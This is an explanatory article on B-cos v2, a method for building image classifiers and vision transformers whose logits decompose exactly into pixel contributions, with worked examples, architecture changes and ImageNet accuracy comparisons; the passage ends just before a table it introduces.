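# B-cos v2: inherently interpretable CNNs and vision transformers

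## What a B-cos network computes and what the first version lacked

B-cos v2 is a method for building image classifiers whose scores break down exactly into contributions from individual pixels. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) describe it in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, which IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence published in June 2024. Moritz Böhle, Navdeeppal Singh and Bernt Schiele worked at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, and Mario Fritz at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security. They released their code and trained models with the paper.

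The method replaces the dot product that each artificial neuron computes and keeps most of the rest of the architecture. It works for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image, and for vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and mix information between them. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) introduced the replacement operation a year earlier, but only for CNNs.

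### Why explaining a classifier is hard

An image classifier turns pixel values into one raw score, or logit, per class. To find out why the "owl" logit is high, people usually use a post-hoc explanation, a separate method that takes the trained model and draws a heatmap over the image. The heatmap should be faithful, meaning that it marks every region that substantially influences the output and no others. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) uses this definition and warns that looking at a heatmap is a poor way to check whether it is faithful.

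*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some heatmaps depend very little on what the network has learned. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random values, block by block from the top, and recomputed the heatmaps at each step. Guided Backpropagation, a widely used method, gave the same map however much of the network they had randomized. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their maps did change. Others, such as Integrated Gradients, were in between. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks had been randomized, although the signs of the attributions no longer matched the original ones.

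Post-hoc methods also disagree with each other. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (cited in Sarpong and Commey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). Böhle built tests in which certain image regions could not have affected the output, and found that some of the most popular methods are provably unfaithful (*Towards Designing Inherently Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, 2024).

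Most conventional networks have an exact summary for each image. They use an activation function called ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. For any one image, each ReLU is either passing or blocking, so the whole network acts as a matrix multiplication plus a constant, and the gradient gives the matrix. But the row of that matrix for "owl" looks like noise when displayed as a picture. *SmoothGrad* (2017) suggests this may be because the derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny changes to the image, since nothing in ordinary training makes them vary smoothly. Böhle and his co-authors changed the network rather than the explanation method, so that a person could understand its exact summary.

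### The B-cos transformation

A conventional neuron with weight vector w and input x computes w · x, which equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them. The B-cos transformation first rescales w to length 1 (written ŵ) and then multiplies the dot product by an extra power of the cosine:

B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

The cosine measures how closely the input aligns with the direction of the weights. The exponent B sets how strongly the neuron suppresses poorly aligned inputs. With B=1, the extra factor disappears and the neuron is linear. B-cos v2 normally uses B=2.

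Suppose a neuron with B = 2 and weight w = (1, 0) receives the input x = (3, 4). The weight already has length 1, and x has length 5. Their dot product is 3 and their cosine is 3/5 = 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Equivalently, the neuron applies the effective weight 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0) to the input. A weight pointing the same way as x, namely (0.6, 0.8), has cosine 1 and gives 5, the largest output any weight can produce for this input. Raising B widens the gap. At B = 3, the misaligned neuron's output falls to 1.08 while the aligned neuron's stays at 5.

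Böhle and his co-authors were new in using the operation for interpretability. They acknowledge that *Decoupled Networks* (Liu et al., 2018) had already tested an equivalent of the B=2 case to improve accuracy.

### From one neuron to one matrix

Stack the neurons of a layer and their effective weights form a matrix, each row being a unit weight vector shrunk by its own cosine factor. The layer's output is that matrix times the layer's input. The matrix depends on the input, which is why the authors call such a model dynamic linear. The next layer does the same to what it receives, and a product of matrices is itself a matrix, so for a network of L layers:

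f(x) = W̃_L · … · W̃_2 · W̃_1 · x = W(x) x

Here each W̃ is the effective matrix that its layer applied while processing this particular x.

The example extends to two layers. Suppose the first layer has two neurons, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). For x = (3, 4), their cosines are 0.6 and 0.8, and their outputs are 1.8 and 3.2. The second layer is a single neuron with weight (0.6, 0.8) that takes these outputs as its input. Its dot product is 3.64, its cosine is about 0.991, and its output is about 3.61. Multiplying the two layers' effective matrices gives W(x) ≈ (0.357, 0.635), and applying W(x) to (3, 4) also gives about 3.61.

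The contribution map for a class is the corresponding row of W(x) multiplied elementwise by the input. In the two-layer example it is about (1.07, 2.54). For an image, summing the map over the colour channels gives one number per pixel. The same calculation gives a contribution map for any neuron in an intermediate layer.

These contributions sum exactly to the logit, so the explanation is complete. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, defines completeness more generally as the requirement that attributions add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for a reference input. A B-cos network outputs zero for an all-zero input, so with that reference the difference is the logit itself. This requires a network without bias terms, the constants that conventional networks add at each layer. These constants can't be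 attributed to any pixel, so even the exact matrix of a conventional network leaves part of the logit unexplained.

### How W(x) differs from the gradient

In a ReLU network without bias terms, W(x) and the gradient are the same thing. In a B-cos network they come apart, because changing the input also changes the cosine factors. The example neuron computes x₁²/‖x‖ when x₁ is positive. Its derivatives at (3, 4) are

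- with respect to x₁: 2·3/5 − 27/125 = 0.984
- with respect to x₂: −(9·4)/125 = −0.288

The effective weight was (0.6, 0). Yet multiplying the gradient by the input gives 2.952 − 1.152 = 1.8, the same total.

This result holds in general. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved that input times gradient is complete for any network whose output scales in proportion to its input, and that it then equals Integrated Gradients measured from zero. A B-cos neuron scales this way because doubling x doubles the dot product and leaves the angle unchanged, and so does a stack of B-cos layers. The neuron therefore has two complete explanations, (1.8, 0) and (2.952, −1.152), and completeness is not enough to choose between them. Completeness also doesn't guarantee that an explanation is useful. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility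 Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that complete and linear methods, including Integrated Gradients, can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

The argument for W(x) is that it holds the weights the model applied to this input. But the contribution map gives x₂ exactly zero, even though raising x₂ from 4 to 5 lowers the neuron's output from 1.8 to about 1.54 by turning x further from w. The gradient does reflect this effect. So W(x) explains how the network computed this output but is an unreliable guide to what a small change in the image would do. Two networks that compute the same function by different operations can also have different W(x), which violates implementation invariance, an axiom that Sarpong and Commey list.

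W(x) does more than restate the network's computation because it is readable, and that readability depends on its weights aligning with the input. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026), which extends the method to graph-structured data, notes that ReLU networks can also be rewritten as an input-dependent matrix, but that their weights generally do not align with the input in any comparable way.

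### Why training should align the weights

The argument that B-cos weights come to resemble relevant parts of the image has four premises.

1. A B-cos neuron's output cannot exceed the length of its input, because its weight vector has length 1 and a cosine is at most 1.
2. The neuron reaches that limit only when its weights point in exactly the direction of the input.
3. A network built from such neurons also has a maximum output for each input, and reaches it only if every neuron reaches its own.
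4. Training with binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, lowers the loss by raising the correct class's logit.

Training therefore pushes the weights to align with the inputs. Because the same weights are applied to every image, the most useful directions are those that many images of a class share and other images lack. A larger B penalises misalignment more, which strengthens this tendency.

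The third premise describes a limit that no useful classifier approaches. If every neuron in a layer matched the same input, they would all have identical weights, and the layer would pass on only a single number. The argument shows that training pushes the weights to align with the input, but experiments are needed to measure how closely they do. Binary cross-entropy also lowers the logits of wrong classes, which a network can achieve with weights that point away from the input. B-cos v2 adjusts the training to discourage this.

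*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) states that when B is large and a neuron's output is far from zero, its weights must be nearly aligned with its input. At B=2 this holds only loosely. The example neuron's weights are at 53 degrees to its input, and it still produces 36% of its maximum output.

Experiments in the 2022 paper support this prediction. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the best weight vector for a linear classifier changed when Böhle and colleagues rearranged the other class. At high B, it pointed towards the target cluster in both arrangements. They then trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with B ranging from 1 to 2.5. As B rose, the rows of W(x) for "horse" and "car" looked more like the objects, and scores on a localisation test improved. Accuracy rose from 93.5% at B=1 to a peak of 93.8% at B=1.25,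 then fell to 93.2% at B=2 and 92.4% at B=2.5. Some readability was therefore gained with little or no loss of accuracy, but the network with the strongest alignment was about one point less accurate than the one at B=1.

### The 2022 version

The same group had already built dynamic linear networks with aligned weights in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021), but those used purpose-built units. Böhle and colleagues designed B-cos to fit into existing architectures, though the 2022 version required extensive changes to them. They replaced every convolutional and fully connected layer with a B-cos version, then removed the ReLUs, the max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood) and the batch normalisation (which rescales activations using statistics gathered over many images). They did this to maintain the alignment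 pressure and ensure that a single matrix could still summarise the network.

The cosine factor is non-linear, so a B-cos network can work without an activation function. A plain version with B=2 reached 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to a conventional ResNet-20. The main models, however, used MaxOut, which gives each neuron two B-cos units and passes on the larger output. At least one of the two units must still align well with the input to produce a strong output, so training still encourages alignment. These networks were much easier to train than ones with ReLU.

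On ImageNet, the standard large benchmark of photographs, they compared four B-cos networks, trained from scratch for 100 epochs (passes through the data), with publicly available conventional models:

| Architecture | Conventional | B-cos (2022) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% | +0.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% | −1.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% | −1.1 |
| Inception v3 | 77.3% | 75.4% | −1.9 |

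A 200-epoch run with a better learning-rate schedule raised the B-cos DenseNet-121's accuracy to 74.4%, level with the conventional model. The comparison somewhat favours B-cos because MaxOut doubles the weights, giving the B-cos model 15.8 million parameters against 7.9 million. A B-cos version shrunk to 8.0 million parameters scored 73.2%, and one without MaxOut, at 7.9 million, scored 72.6%. At equal size, switching to B-cos therefore lowers accuracy by about one to two points.

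Normalising the weights and calculating the cosine factors also made training and inference take up to 60% longer than in conventional models of the same size. The authors expected a better implementation to reduce this overhead.

Without batch normalisation, the signal faded towards zero over many layers because B-cos neurons shrink whatever is poorly aligned. The first version compensated by multiplying each layer's output by a constant, with a strength setting chosen by experiment for each architecture (100 for DenseNets and ResNets, 200 for Inception and 1,000 for VGG). A second hand-picked constant rescaled the final output. The network could still be summarised as a matrix with these fixed multipliers, but anyone converting a new architecture would have had to find suitable values first.

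The first version did not include transformers. Böhle and colleagues named them as an important next step because they were quickly displacing CNNs, but left open how to combine them with B-cos layers. In v2, the group brought normalisation back in a form compatible with complete explanations and extended the method to attention layers.

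## Converting a standard CNN or vision transformer

The v2 conversion changes a standard architecture, such as a ResNet-50, in a few places. Some changes keep W(x) an exact summary of the network, and others make W(x) easier to interpret. Böhle and colleagues then train the converted network from scratch.

### Six colour channels

Each pixel in an image normally has red, green and blue values between 0 and 1, and a black pixel is (0, 0, 0). In a dynamic linear model, a pixel's contribution is its values times the weights, so a black pixel contributes zero to every class, whatever the weights. Because training rewards a large logit for the correct class, the network would learn to rely more on bright regions.

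Böhle and colleagues therefore add three inverted channels and encode each pixel as [r, g, b, 1−r, 1−g, 1−b]. The six numbers sum to 3 for every colour, so black, now (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), can contribute as much as white. Colours are still not all equal, because the length of the input vector limits a B-cos neuron's output, and that length is 1.22 for mid-grey but 1.73 for black and white.

The second reason for using six channels is to show W(x) in colour. Alignment makes the weights point in the same direction as the relevant pixels but doesn't fix their length, so the direction alone has to identify the colour. With three channels it can't, because the almost black pixel (0.001, 0, 0) points in the same direction as pure red (1, 0, 0). With six channels, the two are 48 degrees apart. To display a weight vector, B-cos v2 rescales each pair of channels (such as the weights for r and 1−r) to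 sum to 1, and the resulting r, g and b values give an ordinary RGB colour.

*B-cosification* (Arya, Rao et al., 2024) converts networks already trained on three channels and can reuse their first-layer weights. Standard networks subtract each channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so a normalized inverted channel is exactly the negative of the normalized original. A weight w for red can therefore become w/2 for red and −w/2 for inverted red without changing the layer's output.

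### Replacing the layers

Next, every fully connected or convolutional layer becomes a B-cos layer. In a convolution, the input x is the patch under the filter, so each position has its own cosine factor. The layer computes these cosines by convolving the input with the unit-norm filter and dividing each result by the norm of its patch.

Most v2 models also drop the activation functions. Arya and colleagues keep ReLU because the trained weights depend on it. Removing it from a ResNet-18 lowered ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning from 71.5% to 63.4%. ReLU still allows an exact summary because it is MaxOut with the second weight vector set to zero.

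The conversion also removes every bias term. The effect on the contribution maps depends on the network. Arya and colleagues measured the localisation score, which is the share of positive attribution that falls on the correct image in a grid of several. For ResNet-18, the score was 87.6% without biases and 47.2% with them, at almost the same accuracy. But for one ResNet-50, it was 92.7% without biases and 92.6% with them. A good localisation score therefore doesn't show that an explanation is complete.

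The last change to a CNN swaps its final two steps. A standard ResNet averages its features over all positions and then classifies the average. Böhle and colleagues instead classify at every position and then average the results, which makes localisation easier to test on images of different sizes. The order makes no difference with a linear classifier, but it does with a B-cos classifier because that is non-linear.

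Suppose two positions have features of length 1, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 to the weights for "owl". If a classifier with B=2 processes them separately, they contribute in the ratio 0.81 to 0.09, so the better match supplies 90% of the total. If the network averages the features first, the same cosine factor scales both contributions, so the better match supplies only 75%. This may explain an ablation by Arya and colleagues, in which averaging first left ResNet-18's accuracy at 71.5% but reduced localisation from 86.8% to 63.8%.

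### Choosing B

The exponent B is the only new setting the user has to choose. The table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracies alongside results for an ImageNet ResNet-18 that Arya and colleagues fine-tuned at different values of B.

| B | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ResNet-18 accuracy | ResNet-18 localisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 93.5% | 70.7% | 33.8% |
| 1.25 | 93.8% | 71.5% | 68.1% |
| 1.5 | 93.7% | 71.6% | 84.2% |
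| 1.75 | 93.7% | 71.6% | 86.6% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 71.5% | 87.4% |
| 2.25 | 92.6% | – | – |
| 2.5 | 92.4% | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, better localisation comes with somewhat lower accuracy. On ImageNet, most of the localisation gain occurs by B=1.5. Raising B from 1.5 to 2 adds about three points of localisation for ResNet-18, four for DenseNet-121 and one for ResNet-50, and barely changes accuracy. The ImageNet figures come from single runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Arya and colleagues also let ResNet-18 learn B during training. This gave 71.7% accuracy and 89.3% localisation, which they considered too small an improvement to justify the extra complexity.

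### Normalisation without hidden constants

The first version relied on hand-picked constants to stop the signal fading in deep networks. For the larger v2 models, Böhle and colleagues used normalisation layers, which rescale the signal automatically. A normalisation layer computes

Norm(x) = γ × (x − mean) / √variance + β

where γ and β are learned. The types of normalisation differ in which activations they use for the mean and variance:

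- BatchNorm: one channel, across all positions and all images in a batch
- InstanceNorm: one channel, across all positions in one image
- LayerNorm: all channels and positions in one image
- PositionNorm: all channels at one position

Dividing by √variance is non-linear, but for any given image it is multiplication by a number, so W(x) can include it along with the cosine factors. W(x) can't include β, which adds the same constant for every image.

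Subtracting the mean is harmless if the layer calculates it from the current image, since subtracting an average of the inputs is a linear operation on them. But after training, BatchNorm normally uses a running average saved from the training images, so it subtracts a constant that does not depend on the current image.

For example, suppose an activation is 4, the saved mean is 3, the variance is 4, γ=1 and β=0.5. BatchNorm outputs 1, of which 4/2 = 2 comes from the activation and −1.5 + 0.5 = −1 comes from the constants. Later layers multiply that −1 by their effective matrices, so its effect on the logits varies from image to image.

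v2 therefore sets β to zero in every normalisation layer of its CNNs, an approach that Mohan and colleagues had used for image denoising. BatchNorm also loses its centring term, which leaves

BatchNorm(x) = γ × x / √variance

When Arya and colleagues kept the centring term, ResNet-18's accuracy dropped only from 71.5% to 71.0%, but its localisation score fell from 86.8% to 28.8%.

To measure how much biases can affect a decision, Böhle and colleagues trained B-cos versions of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with different normalisation layers and left the biases in. For each test image, they calculated how much of the gap between the top two logits came from the biases. Under BatchNorm and InstanceNorm, biases accounted for most of the gap, so a contribution map for these models would have left out the main reason the top class beat the runner-up. Under LayerNorm the biases were not decisive, and under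 PositionNorm they seemed to favour the runner-up.

### What normalisation does to the alignment argument

The original argument for alignment relied on weight vectors of length 1, so that training could change their direction but not their length. Arya and colleagues point out that this constraint can't explain alignment when BatchNorm follows the layer. Doubling the layer's weights doubles its output, but it also doubles the standard deviation that BatchNorm divides by, so the final result is the same. Fixing the length of the weights therefore has no effect on what the two layers compute together. They add that this applies only to layers followed by normalisation, and not all layers are. A standard ResNet, for instance, has no normalisation after its classifier.

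Normalisation weakens the argument in another way. If a neuron's outputs are small because its weights are badly aligned, BatchNorm scales them back up, and training can increase them further by raising γ. The group had recognised part of this problem a few months before v2. In *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023) list three requirements for alignment: each layer's output must be bounded, it must reach its maximum only when the layer's weights align with its input, and its size must carry through to the output of the whole model. They say that normalising a layer's output violates the third. v2 nevertheless uses normalisation throughout its larger models.

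A weaker version of the argument still holds, because the cosine depends on the direction of the weights, not their length. For two inputs of equal length with cosines of 0.9 and 0.3, a linear neuron's outputs have a ratio of 3 to 1. At B=2 the ratio is 9 to 1, regardless of the weights' length. BatchNorm without centring divides both outputs by the same number, so the ratio doesn't change. The network can now produce large logits without close alignment, but each neuron still responds disproportionately to inputs closely aligned with its weights.

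The ResNet-18 results in the table support this version. Arya and colleagues didn't normalise the weights in that experiment, yet localisation rose from 33.8% at B=1 to 87.4% at B=2. The v2 ResNet-18, which has unit-length weights, scored 88.0% in their tests. So most of the improvement comes from B and doesn't require unit-length weights. Localisation only measures where the attribution falls, not whether the weights point along the input. But the colour images of W(x) from the fine-tuned networks look similar to those from v2 models, which suggests that the weights still align with the input.

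Weight length matters in transformers, where some layers have no normalisation directly after them. Arya and colleagues' ViT-B reached 76.9% accuracy with normalised weights and 75.3% without. Their smallest model, ViT-Ti, did slightly worse with normalised weights (68.5% against 69.3%). The comparison did not cover localisation.

### Attention and position

A vision transformer turns each image patch into a vector called a token, then passes the tokens through alternating attention layers and small fully connected networks. Much of it converts in the same way as a CNN, because the step that creates the tokens is a convolution and the fully connected networks are equivalent to convolutions with 1×1 filters. Attention and the way the model represents position have to be handled separately.

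Attention lets each token collect information from the others. For token i, it computes

output_i = Σ_j a_ij(X) × V x_j

where x_j is token j, V is the learned value matrix and X stands for all the tokens together. The attention weights a_ij come from comparing a query vector, Q x_i, with a key vector, K x_j, for every token j. A softmax then makes the weights positive and scales them to sum to 1. For any one image, the attention weights are just numbers, so the output is a matrix times the tokens. Conventional attention is therefore already dynamic linear.

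W(x) includes the attention weights but doesn't show how the input determines them. If a patch affects the output only by changing where other tokens attend, the map assigns it no contribution. The same is true of a pixel that affects the output only by changing a cosine factor.

A transformer runs several of these attention operations in parallel and combines their outputs with a projection matrix U. Böhle and colleagues turn only U into a B-cos layer and leave the query, key and value computations linear. This worked best in their experiments. They think this may be because linear queries and keys suit the softmax better.

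Attention alone ignores token order, so transformers usually add a learned vector to each token to mark its position. v2 keeps these positional embeddings. Like the biases that v2 removes from CNNs, they are constants that don't come from the image. They contribute to each logit, so the explanations of v2's ViTs are incomplete. Böhle and colleagues report that the embeddings didn't make the explanations less interpretable in practice, and leave removing them to future work. Repeating the ResNet-20 test on a ViT would show how much of a decision the maps leave out.

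### The January 2023 transformer

*Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* had already presented a design that avoids this problem. Böhle and colleagues took features from a frozen B-cos DenseNet-121, after 13, 38 or 87 layers, and trained a transformer on top. They used MaxOut and made the value computation and the output projection B-cos layers. To meet their third requirement for alignment, they applied LayerNorm only to calculate the attention weights, so it never rescaled the signal.

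They also avoided adding position vectors to the tokens. A B-cos layer would have to align with the sum of content and position, and they expected this to tie what the model learned about an object to particular places in the image. Instead, each attention head learned a matrix of attention biases between positions. One version added this matrix to the attention scores before the softmax. The other applied a softmax to the matrix and multiplied the attention weights by the result. Both versions keep the explanation complete because position only changes the attention weights, which are part of W(x). The multiplicative version was clearly more accurate in B-cos ViTs, though preliminary experiments with conventional ViTs showed no significant benefit.

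In ablations with LayerNorm in its usual place, the model trained on 13-layer features barely used attention, because the signal that bypassed the attention layers was about 100,000 times larger than their output. Moving LayerNorm brought the two to a similar scale and improved accuracy. In other ablations, using B=1 instead of B=2 in the value and output projections made little difference, and MaxOut helped only the smallest models.

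v2 dropped MaxOut, put LayerNorm back in its usual place without biases, and trained the whole transformer from scratch. The result is closer to a standard ViT and doesn't need a pre-trained B-cos CNN, but its explanations are no longer complete.

### Language models, diffusion models and graph networks

Other researchers have since applied the conversion outside image classification. In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted the language models BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT into text classifiers whose explanations assign a contribution to each word or word fragment. They removed the biases and the activation functions in the prediction head, and replaced all linear layers with B-cos layers, using B=1.5. BERT's accuracy fell by about one point on two datasets and by 4.2 points on IMDB film reviews.

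Higher values of B did more harm than they do in image models. On a hate-speech dataset, the explanations became so sparse that they ranked words poorly, and the model relied more on spurious cues. The conventional model labelled 53% of test examples containing the word "black" as positive, close to the true rate of 49%. The B-cos model labelled 57% of them positive at B=1.5 and 74% at B=2.5.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are harder to convert. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* describes a B-cos version of the main network in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Its output has six channels, like its input, because each output becomes the next step's input. The network receives a noisy image, a text prompt and a time step. Explanations of the prompt's effect are incomplete because the noisy image and time step act like biases. In one example,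 an image reconstructed from the prompt's contributions alone closely matched the generated image, after a correction that made each pair of channels sum to 1. The B-cos models produced worse images than conventional ones.

In graph networks, which process data such as molecules as nodes and connections, Groß and colleagues preserve dynamic linearity by adding up information from neighbouring nodes. This gives an exact contribution for every node, with only a small loss in the network's accuracy. For handwritten digits represented as graphs, they encode brightness s as [s, 1−s], a greyscale version of the six-channel encoding. They supply each node's position as an ordinary input feature, so its effect appears in the contribution map, whereas the effect of the positional embeddings in v2's ViTs does not.

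## Training the network and the accuracy it reaches

The loss partly determines what kind of evidence a B-cos network learns to use, so Böhle and colleagues adjusted it as well as the architecture.

### The logit bias

Binary cross-entropy uses a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to turn each class's score z into a separate probability, so the probabilities for different classes don't have to sum to 1. If z were simply the logit, a logit of zero would mean a probability of 50%. An untrained ImageNet model would then assign far too high a probability to each of the 999 wrong classes, and it could lower the loss fastest by finding evidence against them.

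Böhle and colleagues want the network to find evidence for the correct class instead. They therefore add a fixed constant, the logit bias, to every logit before applying the sigmoid. For C classes it is

b = log(1/(C − 1))

For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, b = log(1/999) ≈ −6.9, so a logit of zero now gives a probability of 1/1000. A probability of 99% requires z ≈ 4.6, so the logit must reach about 11.5.

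With the logit bias, the correct class contributes 6.9 to the loss when all logits are zero, and the 999 wrong classes contribute about 1.0 combined. Without it, each class would contribute 0.69, and the wrong classes would account for 99.9% of the total.

The explanations remain complete with the logit bias. The bias is added after the logit is computed, so the contribution map still sums exactly to the logit. It is also the same for every class, so it can't change which class scores highest.

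### Evidence from the image edges

Some ImageNet models with normalisation layers still relied on negative evidence. In a ResNet-18, the contribution maps highlighted the edges of the image, especially the top edge, whatever the image showed. The network had learned to draw a large positive contribution from the edges for every class, and seemed to use the object in the image to lower the scores of classes that didn't match.

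Suppose there are three classes and the image shows an owl:

| Contribution from | Owl | Dog | Car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image edge | +12 | +12 | +12 |
| Object | 0 | −12 | −12 |
| Logit | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The classification is correct, and the map for "owl" accounts for the logit exactly, but it shows only the edge, which contains no information about owls.

Böhle and colleagues exposed this by subtracting the mean logit over all classes, which in a dynamic linear model is the same as subtracting the mean contribution map. In the example, the mean contribution is +12 from the edge and −8 from the object, so subtracting it leaves "owl" with 0 from the edge and +8 from the object. The corrected maps for the ResNet-18 also focused on the objects, which suggests that the edges were adding the same amount to every class.

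They suspected the loss, because binary cross-entropy favors very negative logits for every class but the correct one. The gradients support this. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is p − t, where p is the predicted probability and t is the target, normally 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With the logit bias, a logit of zero gives p = 0.001, so the derivative is −0.999 for the correct class and +0.001 for each wrong class. The derivatives for the 999 wrong classes add up to +0.999, which equals the correct class's derivative in magnitude. The derivative for a wrong class also never reaches 0, because p never does, so the loss always favors lowering that logit further.

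B-cos v2 changes the target for wrong classes from 0 to 1/C, where C is the number of classes. For a wrong class, the difference between the predicted probability p and the target t is then zero when the logit is zero, and training pushes a negative logit back toward zero. The best weights for a wrong class therefore give no net response to the image.

This removes the reward for negative evidence but doesn't rule out the edge strategy. The logits in the example (12, 0 and 0) still fit the new targets, because the loss depends only on each class's total. The evidence that the change works is visual. In the examples shown, the retrained ResNet-18's maps concentrate on the objects. Böhle and colleagues preferred to change what the model learned rather than keep the old model and show people the corrected maps.

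### Three training recipes

The VGGs, ResNets and DenseNets train for 90 epochs and the ResNeXt for 100. They use the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 256 images. The learning rate rises linearly for five epochs (the warm-up) and then falls to zero along a cosine curve. The only data augmentation is random cropping and horizontal flipping.

Gradients tend to be much smaller in B-cos networks than in conventional ones, so a clipping threshold chosen for a conventional network may not work for a B-cos network. Böhle and colleagues use adaptive gradient clipping, which limits each gradient relative to the size of the weights it updates, so they don't have to search for a threshold by hand.

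The second recipe lasts 600 epochs and uses batches of 1,024 images. It augments the images much more heavily, for example by blending pairs of them, pasting part of one into another and erasing random rectangles. It also keeps a running average of the weights. Böhle and colleagues evaluated both the averaged and the final weights on the ImageNet validation set and reported whichever did better. This slightly favours these models, because the same images were used to choose the weights and to measure accuracy.

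Böhle and colleagues trained the vision transformers with a 90-epoch protocol that Beyer, Zhai and Kolesnikov published in 2022. The largest models diverged early in training, so the researchers lengthened the warm-up for those models from 10,000 to 50,000 steps. This is more than a fifth of the run at a batch size of 512, which these models needed to fit in memory.

### How large the accuracy gap is

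The table gives ImageNet accuracy for a selection of v2 models, with the difference from the baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Epochs | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 90 | 75.9% | −0.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 90 | 76.6% | −1.7 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 100 | 75.6% | −2.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 600 | 79.5% | −1.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 600 | 80.2% | −2.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 600 | 77.5% | −5.0 |
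| ConvNeXt-Base | 600 | 79.7% | −4.4 |
| ViT-Ti | 90 | 60.0% | −10.3 |
| ViT-B | 90 | 74.4% | −0.9 |
| ViT_C-B | 90 | 77.1% | +0.3 |
| ViT_C-L | 90 | 77.8% | −0.1 |

The CNN baselines are published results for models in torchvision, a standard software library. Böhle and colleagues trained the transformer baselines themselves under the same protocol as the B-cos transformers, so that comparison is less affected by differences in training.

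B-cos v2 describes B-cos models as similar in accuracy to conventional ones. This is fair for the short CNN training recipe, where all eleven B-cos CNNs score below their baselines, but by only 1.1 points on average.

Longer training improves the B-cos models but widens their gap to the conventional baselines. The B-cos ResNet-50 gains 3.6 points from the 600-epoch recipe, while its baseline gains 4.8. ConvNeXt, a newer CNN design, loses the most accuracy in its B-cos version. The conventional ConvNeXt-Tiny beats the conventional ResNet-50 by 1.6 points, but the B-cos ConvNeXt-Tiny is 2.0 points behind the B-cos ResNet-50. Böhle and colleagues note that ConvNeXt's developers carefully tuned the training recipe for the conventional version, and they expect similar effort to help the B-cos version.

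For transformers, the accuracy gap between B-cos and conventional models narrows as the models grow. Without the convolutional layers in front, it shrinks from 10.3 points for the smallest model to 5.2, 0.9 and 0.7 for the larger ones. This is partly because the conventional models improve little at larger sizes. The conventional ViT-L is only 1.4 points better than the much smaller ViT-S. These results don't show whether B-cos models would keep pace under a training recipe that let large conventional transformers improve further.

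Böhle and colleagues also report that the accuracy gap between B-cos and standard CNNs disappears when the standard CNNs have no bias terms either. Seven of the eleven B-cos CNNs are within 0.6 points of their bias-free baselines, and the other four are ahead by 2.4 to 6.2 points. The B-cos ResNet-101 has the largest lead, although it is 1.1 points below its standard baseline. Its lead is mostly due to the baseline's drop from 77.4% to 70.1% when the biases were removed. The bias-free ResNet-101 scored lower than the bias-free ResNet-34, which reached 72.2%, and this suggests that the larger network had trouble training.

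This comparison is useful to someone who needs a network without biases, because the B-cos transformation lowers accuracy little or not at all in such a network. Someone deciding whether to replace an ordinary ResNet-101 would compare 76.3% with 77.4%.

### What the new design contributed

Three CNN architectures appear in both the 2022 paper and v2. With the short recipe, VGG-11 went from 69.6% to 69.0%, ResNet-34 from 71.7% to 72.1%, and DenseNet-121 from 73.3% to 73.6%. At similar training lengths, then, the new design barely changed accuracy. (VGG-11's gap went from +0.6 to −1.4 mainly because v2 used a stronger baseline, probably the VGG-11 with batch normalisation.)

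v2 matched those results without MaxOut, however, and so with half the weights. Against the 2022 DenseNet-121 without MaxOut (72.6%), v2 is a point better. Some of that point may come from the training schedule. In 2022, Böhle and colleagues used a lower learning rate and cut it tenfold after 60 epochs, without the warm-up and cosine decay of v2. Their 200-epoch MaxOut model, which did have those features, beat v2's 90-epoch result.

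The best accuracy rose from 75.4% in 2022 to 80.2% in v2, an increase of 4.8 points. The 600-epoch training recipe accounts for 3.6 of those points, judging by the ResNet-152 trained with and without it. The new design's main benefit is practical. *B-cos Networks v2*, the code documentation by Böhle, Singh and colleagues, describes the v2 models as more efficient and easier to train than the originals.

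### Starting from a trained network

Instead of training from scratch, B-cosification keeps a conventional network's trained weights, changes its architecture and then fine-tunes it. Arya and colleagues expected that a sudden change might ruin the weights, so they also tried gradual changes. Raising B from 1 to 2 over 90 epochs gave a ResNet-18 70.2% accuracy, compared with 71.5% when they set B to 2 at the start. Shrinking the biases gradually gave between 71.2% and 71.6%, no real improvement on deleting them at once. They chose to make both changes abruptly.

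The table compares the v2 models with models fine-tuned for up to 90 epochs. Its last column shows how many epochs of fine-tuning it took to match v2's accuracy.

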